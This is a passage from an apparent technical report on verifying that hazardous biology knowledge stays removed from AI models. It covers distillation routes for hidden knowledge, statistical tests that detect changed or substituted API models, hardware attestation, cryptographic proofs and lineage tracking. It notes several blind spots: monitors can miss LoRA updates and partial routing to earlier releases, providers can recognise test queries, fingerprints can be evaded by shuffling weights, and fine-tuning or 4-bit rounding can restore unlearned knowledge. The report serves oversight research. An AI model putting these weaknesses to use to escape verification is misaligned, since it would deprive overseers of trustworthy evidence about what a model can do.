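Hidden patterns in unrelated text are the least likely route for detailed knowledge. They can pass on a preference, but a preference contains very little information. A student that comes to prefer tigers has learned one choice out of 16, whereas to help with a weapon it would have to learn many independent facts. The GPT-2 student recovered about 780 such facts, each a choice among 1,000, but it had the teacher's probabilities for thousands of closely related inputs.

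The trigger experiments support the same conclusion. Students trained on a teacher's number lists or written answers picked up almost none of its trained refusals, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to the trigger affecting the teacher's output only when it appears. Dang and colleagues also failed to pass on a habit of deleting only after a trigger phrase, though their teacher may have learned the habit too weakly. Knowledge of a pathogen mostly affects a model's output when the subject comes up, so it may resemble a triggered behavior more than a general tendency toward destructive actions. But a model trained on a great deal of biology differs in many small ways from one that wasn't, and some of these differences might show in its writing on other subjects.

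A feasible experiment would settle this. *Deep Ignorance* trained models of the same size with and without filtering. A researcher could distil the unfiltered model into a filtered one, using only text with the hazardous biology removed, and compare the result with a student of a filtered teacher. Doing this once with the teacher's written text and once with its output probabilities would show which route matters. Fine-tuning the students on hazardous text afterwards would reveal knowledge that the raw score missed. Shang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, with a filtered teacher and a student that already had the knowledge.

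### A worked successor

A developer might train a new model, N, from random weights on filtered web pages, then improve it with help from an older, unfiltered model, O. If the developer claims that N never learned a certain area of hazardous biology, a verifier needs a list of everything N learned from to assess the claim. That list depends on the lineage records covered later.

| What N learned from | How knowledge could get in | Check |
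|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | Pages the filter missed | Have experts read a random sample of the pages that remain |
| Textbook chapters and practice questions written by O | Explicit statements | Run the classifier on every passage, not just those with key terms |
| O's probabilities on general text | Facts missing from the text, revealed by the probabilities | Use a filtered or unlearned teacher, or have O write text and filter it |
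| Maths and code written by O | Hidden patterns | Compare N with a student of a filtered teacher, using the full amount of data |
| Human answers ranked by O | Hidden patterns in which answers survive | Let a filtered model do the ranking, or make the same comparison |
| A safety teacher fine-tuned from N's own filtered weights | Hazardous text in the fine-tuning data | Filter the fine-tuning data |

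The case in the last row resembles Beam, whose developers trained their safety teacher from their own pretrained model. Such a teacher is as clean as its pretraining data and whatever the developer added later, so it's a better choice than an older model for any task it can do well enough.

A developer with limited time should deal with O's probabilities first, because they can reveal facts that no text filter would catch, and switching to filtered text removes them completely. However, N then learns less from each example. If the developer has already trained N on O's probabilities, filtering afterwards can't undo that, and the developer can only test N.

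Hidden patterns have no content to filter, so the verifier has to compare models instead. The cheapest control is a copy of N saved before it was trained on any of O's data. The verifier fine-tunes both versions on the same hazardous text and records their scores as they learn. If the saved copy needs 1,000 steps to reach 50% on WMDP biology and the finished N needs 100, N probably picked up something from O. A smaller gap would be hard to interpret, because good maths and code data could help N learn every subject faster. A second student, trained on the same kinds of data from a filtered teacher about as capable as O, would separate the two explanations, but the developer would need such a teacher and would have to pay for another training run.

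## Can outsiders tell that a deployed model has changed?

Outsiders can often tell that a deployed model has changed by running statistical tests on its answers. These tests detect quite small changes, in some cases for a few cents. But most of them compare the deployed model with a copy of the model the provider claims to be running, which someone verifying a closed model seldom has. None of these tests can show whether a removed capability has come back.

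### Snapshots and aliases

Most customers reach a large model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive answers. They pick the model by name, which can refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a dated version that the developer presents as fixed. An alias is a product name, often ending in "latest", that the developer can point to a different version at any time.

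*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that companies routinely offer the same weights under several names, including an alias, a snapshot, a free tier and a version that accepts longer prompts. Its survey of 165 models left out "latest" aliases because they don't refer to one stable set of weights.

A removal verdict has to name a snapshot for the same reason, but the name isn't enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators who assess a model once assume that the API keeps serving it afterward, and that users have no practical way to check. A snapshot name also doesn't specify the configuration.

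Some changes become public only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that the model had become too flattering. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts three times that year, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Faults in Anthropic's serving systems also made Claude's answers worse in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody detected these faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

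The Grok and Claude incidents apparently involved the configuration rather than the weights, so a snapshot name would not have revealed them. Anthropic also couldn't have announced a fault it hadn't noticed. Even with a duty to announce changes, which a later section covers, some changes can therefore be detected only by monitoring.

### Model equality tests

A model equality test checks whether a service's answers could have come from a given reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the null hypothesis that nothing differs:

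P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

for every prompt x in the test and every answer y. Here P is the reference model's probability of giving that answer and Q is the service's. The tester can't see these probabilities, so the test works on samples. The tester sends the same prompts to both and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sets of answers is

distance = M(reference, reference) + M(service, service) − 2 · M(reference, service)

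where M is the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two of the reference model's answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the service's answers match in 14, and one of each match in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If both ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To judge whether a distance of 8 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, the tester will still wrongly conclude that they differ about 5% of the time.

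Gao and colleagues tested for model changes using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that they had quantized or watermarked, which means giving their text a hidden statistical pattern. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia passages. The test still detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps.

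A verifier can notice that someone has trained the model further without asking it about weapons, which is useful for checking removal claims. In Doshi and Cooper Stickland's experiments, 100 training steps on ordinary web text were usually enough to bring back the removed biology knowledge. Learning rates and batch sizes vary too much for a direct comparison, but an update of that size would probably show up in answers about other subjects.

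Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company, with the Llama weights that Meta had released. In these tests, run in the summer of 2024, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of the reference weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Even so, 11 of the 31 failed. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that would change the outputs. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company hadn't seen the results before publication.

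Later studies found the test less powerful. Cai, Shi and colleagues report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also tried the simplest check, which is to have the service and a local copy always pick the most probable token and see whether their answers are identical. Across 100 queries, the services' answers never exactly matched the local copy's. Small differences in chips and serving software are the likely cause, so testers need statistics even when the provider is honest.

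### Tests with fewer or shorter answers

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer from the service to each of 100 ordinary prompts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025) also collect 100 answers to each prompt from their own copy of the model. For each token in an answer, they take the logarithm of its position in the copy's list of likely next tokens, and the average is the answer's score. They then compute the percentile of the service's score among the copy's 100 scores for that prompt.

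If the service runs the same model, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts, rᵢ is the i-th smallest percentile, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where rᵢ would fall if the percentiles were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the service's answers are unusual for the claimed model.

Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over the share of requests sent to the changed model, from none to all. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05 by chance, so this one mostly missed the 8-bit versions. Missing them is less worrying for removal claims, because the unlearned models described earlier behaved at 8 bits much as they did at full precision. Hidden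 system prompts designed to override a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages above 0.85.

Bruckner's method uses ten trivial requests for a one-word answer, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100. The tester puts them to the model in four languages and records how often it gives each answer. When asked to choose at random, models consistently favour some answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Without needing the weights, the tester can compare these frequencies with those from a trusted deployment, such as the developer's own service.

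The equal error rate is the test's error rate when it is set to wrongly reject the real model as often as it wrongly accepts an impostor. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language, which takes about 600 queries, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which takes about 120.

Those impostors were other models from the survey, many from different companies, so the error rates don't show how well the method would detect a small update to the same model. The method also doesn't cover models that always reason before answering, which Bruckner excluded because a different process produces their final word.

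### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send a fraction of its requests to a different model to save money or cope with heavy traffic. Even a small fraction matters for a removal claim, because a user can repeat a question. If 5% of requests go to a version that still has the removed knowledge, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of reaching that version at least once.

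If a service sends a random 5% of queries to a different model, a tester who sends 200 queries will get about 10 answers from that model. The chance of getting none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. Recognizing those 10 is harder, because a few of the real model's answers will also look odd.

API-TAIL, published in October 2026, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run each answer through their own copy of the model and calculate

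z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of the t-th token (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise that the copy predicts at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer has a z near zero. The test counts the answers with a z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

If z followed a normal distribution, an honest service would produce such an answer about once in 740 queries, so less than once in a set of 200. Mei and colleagues had to use thresholds between 5 and 8 because honest companies run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, which control how random the wording is. Some discourage repetition, add a system prompt or store the weights at lower precision. Each of these choices can make genuine answers look odd.

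API-TAIL corrects for temperature by finding the single value that brings the average z across the batch closest to zero. This removes any shift that affects every answer and leaves the few that still stand out. Without this step, power fell to zero in three of the four main setups. For the other differences, Mei and colleagues simulated honest services with 16 to 19 combinations of settings and took the threshold from the worst case. When they left out the settings that discourage repetition, they wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

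For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a service fails the audit if more than seven of 200 answers have a z above 3. Suppose a service uses another model for 5% of its answers. If all of that model's answers had a z above 3 and no genuine answers did, the service would fail 79% of the time. If only half of that model's answers did, it would fail 13% of the time. The measured results are in a similar range. The table shows the percentage of 200-query audits that caught each substitute. Short answers have at most 30 tokens. Long answers have up to 400 and use the provider's default settings.

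| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers: 5%, 10%, 25% of requests | Long answers: 5%, 10%, 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 76, 100, 100 | 94, 100, 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29, 83, 100 | 69, 99, 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 23, 73, 98 | 74, 100, 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 9, 33, 73 | 19, 69, 98 |
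| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 11, 42, 78 | 0, 0, 7 |

The previous release was the hardest to detect. This is a problem for anyone tracking updates, because a verifier most needs to distinguish successive versions of the same model. More queries usually help. With 400 short answers, the test detected 10% substitution by the outside provider's copy 62% of the time, up from 33% with fewer. But in long answers, the copy on the developer's platform remained nearly undetectable at every substitution rate and number of queries.

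Two older tests, the model equality test and the rank-based test, did worse under the same conditions. After Mei and colleagues calibrated them to tolerate the same honest differences, neither ever detected 10% substitution with 200 queries. Cai and colleagues had already found that the model equality test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model.

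API-TAIL also counts reduced precision as an honest difference. Its simulated honest services include some with 4-bit weights, and the real services that used a 4-bit format almost always passed its test on short answers. This tolerance is reasonable for a customer checking whether a company is selling the advertised model, but it's a poor fit for a removal verdict, because rounding to 4 bits can bring unlearned knowledge back. A verifier would have to count 4-bit storage as a change and use a test that is sensitive to it.

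### Comparing a closed model with its own past

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the weights of the claimed model. Anyone can download the weights for Llama or Qwen, but a verifier who has tested a closed model on the developer's servers usually has no copy. The verifier can still store the model's outputs on the day of the verdict and compare later outputs with them. Gao and colleagues note that their test also works with earlier outputs from the same API as the reference.

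Two newer methods make such comparisons cheap enough to repeat every hour or every day. The first, logprob tracking, uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the top 5 to 20 tokens. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and repeated this several times. They compared the two dates with

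S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second date, and n is the number of tokens seen. The averages are necessary because the figures fluctuate between identical requests, which the provider may process on different chips or alongside different traffic. A shuffling procedure like the one described earlier then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

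To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. Their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Across all the alterations, it gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the model equality test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for that test. But every method had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

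They also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. At Fireworks, for instance, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. These figures don't separate new weights from new software or hardware, but they suggest that a verdict on a hosted model may apply only to a past configuration within about a year.

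The second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin and colleagues introduced it in 2026. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. When only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the gap between their logits and T is the temperature. At an exact tie, g is zero and each token comes up half the time. Suppose an update widens the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, g/T is 10 and the first token now comes up 99.995% of the time. A prompt with a clear favourite would show nothing, because at that temperature the favourite already comes up practically every time. A change far too small to affect ordinary answers can therefore turn a coin flip into a certainty.

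To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts that don't return the same token every time. For most of the commercial models tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then records how often each token comes up and repeats the measurement later. Chauvin and colleagues tried B3IT on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. In tests on altered open models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

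The verifier has to collect the stored baseline from the artifact it tested. If it examined the weights on a secure machine but collected the baseline from the public service, later comparisons would show only whether the service had changed, and the service might never have run the tested weights. Hardware attestation, covered in the next section, is one way to check that it does. The verifier also has to store outputs on the day of the verdict, because it can't create a baseline afterwards.

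Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A year of hourly checks is 8,760 tests, and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model about 438 times. A monitor would need a much stricter cutoff, or a second test to confirm each alarm. Real but harmless differences in how a model is served can also set off alarms. Bruckner found a median distance of 0.227 between the same model at two providers, compared with 0.140 between two samples of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent change, which the model equality test had flagged every time, to a service that left out the space at the start of each answer.

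### Is a detected change a restored capability?

A test that reacts to one training step or a missing space can't show that a model has relearned anything about weapons. Gao and colleagues used a set of programming problems to check whether a larger distance between two endpoints went with a larger difference in ability. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in score differences. Some pairs were far apart but scored about the same, often because both endpoints got nearly everything wrong in different ways. A verifier who detects a change therefore has to rerun the hazard test to learn anything about the capability.

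Failure to detect a change is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. These tests tend to miss changes such as LoRA fine-tuning and switching some requests to the previous release. Either could matter for a removal claim, and the previous release might date from before the developer removed the knowledge. A provider can also treat queries differently if it recognizes them as tests.

Outsiders cannot detect some changes at all. If a company gave only its trusted users the sensitive biology database described earlier, a tester with an ordinary account would notice nothing.

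## Can a verdict be tied to exact weights and their descendants?

A verifier can tie a verdict to exact weights by taking a cryptographic hash of the tested file and then getting proof that the service runs the same file. Hardware can already supply that proof, though it often slows the server by a few per cent. Tying a verdict to descendants is harder because a fine-tuned or retrained model has a new hash with no visible relation to its parent's. The link has to come from the developer's records or from tests that infer it.

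### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If the verifier hashes the weights on the day of the test and a later file gives the same string, the two files are identical.

Changing a single weight changes a model's entire hash, so a hash identifies an exact version but doesn't measure how much two versions differ. A tiny correction to one weight and a month of training on virology papers both produce a different hash. Two models can even have different hashes and behave identically, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the hash but not the outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025)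 uses this property.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee matching behaviour, because serving software can round the weights to 4 bits as it loads them without changing the file on disk or its hash. The hash therefore has to be recorded in a manifest that also lists the software version and the full configuration. If the verifier hashes each component separately, a later reader can see which one changed.

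The verifier signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the manifest is complete or that any service follows it. The verifier has to compute the weights' hash itself, on the machine that runs the test. If the developer both hosts the test and supplies the hash, the hash could belong to a different file.

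### Attestation by trusted hardware

The remaining step is to show that the service runs the file in the manifest. Statistical tests of the service give only indirect evidence. Cai and colleagues argue that hardware attestation is the most robust method, because it checks what the server has loaded without relying on its outputs.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build a service this way:

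1. The main processor starts a virtual machine with protected memory and opens a secure channel to the graphics chip (GPU), which protects its own memory.
2. During startup, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and the startup files. Those files include a program that checks the rest of the disk, where the inference software (the program that runs the model) is stored.
3. The inference software hashes the weights and compares the result with the expected hash.
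4. The software creates a key pair, which it uses to identify itself and to encrypt its connections with customers.
5. The processor signs a report of its measurements. The customer checks the signature, and checks that the connection uses the key from inside the protected environment.

The weights can stay secret because the customer needs only their hash, but the inference software has to be public so that outsiders can confirm it carries out step 3. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as standing for one fixed hash. The name would then refer to a single snapshot, and the hardware would enforce this.

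Protection slows a server less when it is handling many requests at once. When Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, protection lowered the output from 971 to 943 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15.4%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4–8% on the same type of chip, and smaller ones with larger batches and longer inputs. Chrapek and colleagues also ran models of up to 70 billion parameters entirely on protected CPUs.

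On the newer B200 chip, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a performance loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software settings, as reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for a company in the confidential-computing business, so an independent replication would be useful. The slowdown may be greater when changing models than when running one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which unprotected servers swapped models faster.

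Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware maker. A flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could make a false attestation report look genuine. Each report also covers only the server on one connection. A provider could attest the server that the verifier uses and send other customers to an ordinary one, so every customer's software would have to check the attestation. Attestation also doesn't cover a search engine or database that runs outside the protected environment.

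### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, much like a hash, hides them but stops the provider from swapping in others later. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. Customers then have to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not a chip maker. Someone still has to confirm that the committed weights are the ones the verifier tested.

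Proving the entire computation is far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. Another, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that, at this rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. The 23-day figure seems too high, since a provider with fixed weights should need to commit to them only once, but 18 days of proving would still be too long.

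Even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, would need more than a billion constraints (conditions to check) in a single proof, according to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). NanoZK instead proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, which reduces the memory required.

Checking less of the computation saves much more time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a computation by Llama-2-7B. But the lighter method is a spot check, so a provider who altered only a few values might go undetected.

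*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, also checks only a sample of the computation, drawn from the matrix multiplications that make up most of it. It fixes the commitment to the weights when the developer publishes the model, before anyone chooses what to check, so the provider can't pick weights to suit a particular check. For now, attestation is more practical for large models, and a verifier who distrusts the chip maker could add spot checks like these.

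### What a lineage record contains

Attestation and proofs of inference can show that a service runs a certain file, but not where the file came from. For that, the developer has to keep a lineage record. To support a removal claim, it should include:

- the hash of the weights that training started from, or a statement that they were random
- every data source, including text that other models wrote
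- every teacher model, by hash, and whether the student used its text, its probabilities or its rankings
- every filter, by version, and which data it processed
- every removal step, and when it took place relative to other training

The order of excision and updating matters because REX, which cuts out hazardous experts, preserved far more of the removal when applied after an update than before it. A record that lists both steps without their order would not show which result applies.

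A signature on the record proves that the developer made these statements, but not that they are true. Trusted hardware could also help verify them. Asad and Grunseid measured both training and inference inside a protected environment, and a report from such a training run could in principle link the hashes of the starting weights and the data to the hash of the finished model. The report still wouldn't show whether the data contained hazardous biology, so the verifier would have to inspect a sample.

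Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving the operations it covers on a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on about a billion sequences of that length, so a verifier could check only a small sample of such a run.

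### Tracing a removal from teacher to student

With a detailed enough record, a developer who removes something from a teacher can tell which students need retraining. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) presents PURGE, a method designed for privacy requests that does this on a small scale. It builds on SISA, an older method that splits the training data among many separate models and averages their predictions. To delete one person's data, the developer retrains the one affected model from a saved copy.

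Ordinary distillation breaks this arrangement. If every student model learns from the average of all the teachers, a change to one teacher affects every student. PURGE instead assigns each teacher to exactly one student, though a student may have several teachers. A student with three teachers gets its data in three chunks. The first teacher labels the first chunk, the first two label the second, and all three label the third. If the second teacher has to unlearn something, the student returns to the copy saved before the second chunk and retrains from there, and the other students don't change.

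Compared with retraining all the students, the expected gain in speed is

speed-up = N · (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

where N is the number of students, c is the number of teachers per student, and r is the number of slices in each chunk, with a saved copy after each slice. With 32 teachers, 32 students and one slice per chunk, the fraction is 1 and retraining is 32 times as fast, which matches what Quan and colleagues measured. With eight students, each student has four teachers and the gain is 8 · 120/90, or about 11 times.

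The students were about as accurate as ordinary SISA students. With 32 teachers and 32 students, they scored 97.16% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 83.09% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, while ordinary SISA students scored 97.08% and 83.44%. These are small image classifiers, and on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, even the teachers reached only 30.5%. Large language models are normally single networks, and splitting one into 32 models that each see a fraction of the data would probably weaken it badly. The record-keeping is easier to adopt. If a verifier discovers that a teacher was trained on unfiltered biology data, they can use a record of which students used that teacher, and from what point, to identify which saved copies are still clean.

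### Inferring descent from weights

Records of a model's ancestry may be missing or wrong, particularly for downloadable models that many people modify. A test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues checks whether two models began from independent random weights. The order of the hidden units in a new network is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one model should resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model only by chance. Fine-tuning keeps the order, so the test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and measures whether the matches fall in the same order.

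The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models of the same design. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, over a third of the number used to train the parent.

Someone who wants to hide the relationship can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second version resists shuffling. It matches the units twice, using two sets of internal values that a shuffle must move together, and checks whether the matchings agree. It doesn't give exact error probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated models in the experiments, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the smaller Llama 3.2-3B came from.

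A student distilled into random weights counts as independent in both versions, even if its teacher had extensive knowledge of pathogens. A verifier who has both models' weights can therefore use the tests to check a claim about distillation, by testing whether the student started from fresh weights.

### Inferring descent from outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test, without access to the weights, whether one model descends from another. They compare the next token each model chooses after thousands of random prompts, and infer descent if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected descendant agrees with unrelated control models. They suggest that auditors who find a fault in a base model could use the test to find the models built on it.

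Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones, so an auditor looking for every descendant of a faulty model would miss 10–20% of them. Heavy modification makes descendants harder to find, and badly chosen controls cause false alarms. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other. They didn't test the method against people trying to evade it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) did so for a different method and found that evasion mostly failed unless the evader knew that method's secret details.

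False alarms also build up when an auditor checks many possible ancestors one at a time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares all the candidates together, moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors if it stands out, and repeats until none does. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and the signal weakened with each generation.

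Distillation needs a different test. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that looking at the student alone is unreliable, because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. They therefore compare the student with an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy from before the suspected distillation:

score = loss of the checkpoint − loss of the student

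Both losses are measured on a candidate teacher's text. If the loss fell from 1.2 to 0.8 on one teacher's text and from 1.1 to 1.0 on another's, their scores are 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is the likelier teacher. In all 19 controlled cases, the true teacher stood out from three others. Without the checkpoint, the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for 28.6% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students, while guessing would give 25%. The test requires the models' probabilities, and Rawat and colleagues tried it only on students that had learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training.

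An auditor without an earlier checkpoint can still test for distillation with the method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which uses the student's weights and doesn't need the teacher's. A developer can also plan ahead by watermarking everything an unfiltered model writes. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96–100% of the students of each of four watermarked teachers, at a 5% significance level. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the teacher's words so that the mark shows up more strongly in its students, with little loss of quality. Rawat and colleagues caution that later training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

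### A worked record

Suppose a developer trains a base model from random weights on filtered web pages, and a verifier tests it at 16-bit precision without tools. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on medical papers, another company makes a 4-bit version, and a year later the developer trains a successor. The table shows a shortened lineage record for these models, with invented hashes.

| Model and hash | Starting weights | New data and filter | Teacher | What it inherits |
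|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 3f9a | Random | Web pages, filter version 2 | None | The verdict, for any copy in the tested configuration |
| Medical fine-tune, b27c | 3f9a | Medical papers, filter version 2 | None | Part of the evidence: the starting weights passed |
| 4-bit version, 58d0 | 3f9a | None | None | Part of the evidence: the whole training record, but no scores |
| Successor, e611 | Random | Newer web pages, filter version 3 | An older, unfiltered model, through its probabilities | Nothing |

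Any company that can prove it runs the weights with hash 3f9a in the tested configuration can rely on the verdict. If it adds a search engine, the hash still matches but the configuration doesn't, so the verdict doesn't cover its product.

The verifier can check the 4-bit entry exactly. Simple rounding is repeatable, so the verifier can round 3f9a with the same software and see whether the result hashes to 58d0. For methods that use sample text, such as GPTQ, the verifier would also need that text, and small hardware differences might still change the hash. No new data went into this version, so the filtering evidence applies in full and only the scores are missing.

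Training is much harder to repeat bit for bit, so the verifier would use the weights test for the medical fine-tune. The test could confirm that b27c descends from 3f9a, but not that the hospital used only the papers it listed. If the hospital had skipped the filter, the base model's clean result would be little help.

The weights test can check whether the successor shares starting weights with the older model. Rawat and colleagues' test might confirm which model was its teacher, if the developer kept a checkpoint from before the distillation. Neither test measures the successor's biology capabilities, so the verifier can reuse its questions and procedures but none of its earlier results.

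If the developer had instead used unlearning to remove the knowledge from the base model, the lines for the fine-tune and the 4-bit version would look the same. But their descent from that model would now be a reason to doubt that they lack the knowledge, because fine-tuning and rounding can both undo unlearning.

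## What do laws and company policies require when a model changes?

The European Union's Code of Practice requires a developer to reassess a model before releasing a change that materially alters what the model can do, though the developer mostly judges which changes are material. Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is thousands of times the compute it took to restore unlearned knowledge. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves developers to interpret that term. Both sets of rules address risk in general, and neither sets out a procedure for claims that a capability has been removed.

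### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

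Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as adequate for this purpose. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer that signs the code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, by the time it releases a model.

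Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions of the model on the market, how their risks and safety measures differ, and the system prompt. These details partly identify an artifact, but the measure doesn't require the numerical precision of the weights or a hash of them, so a verifier with only the report couldn't match a verdict to an exact file.

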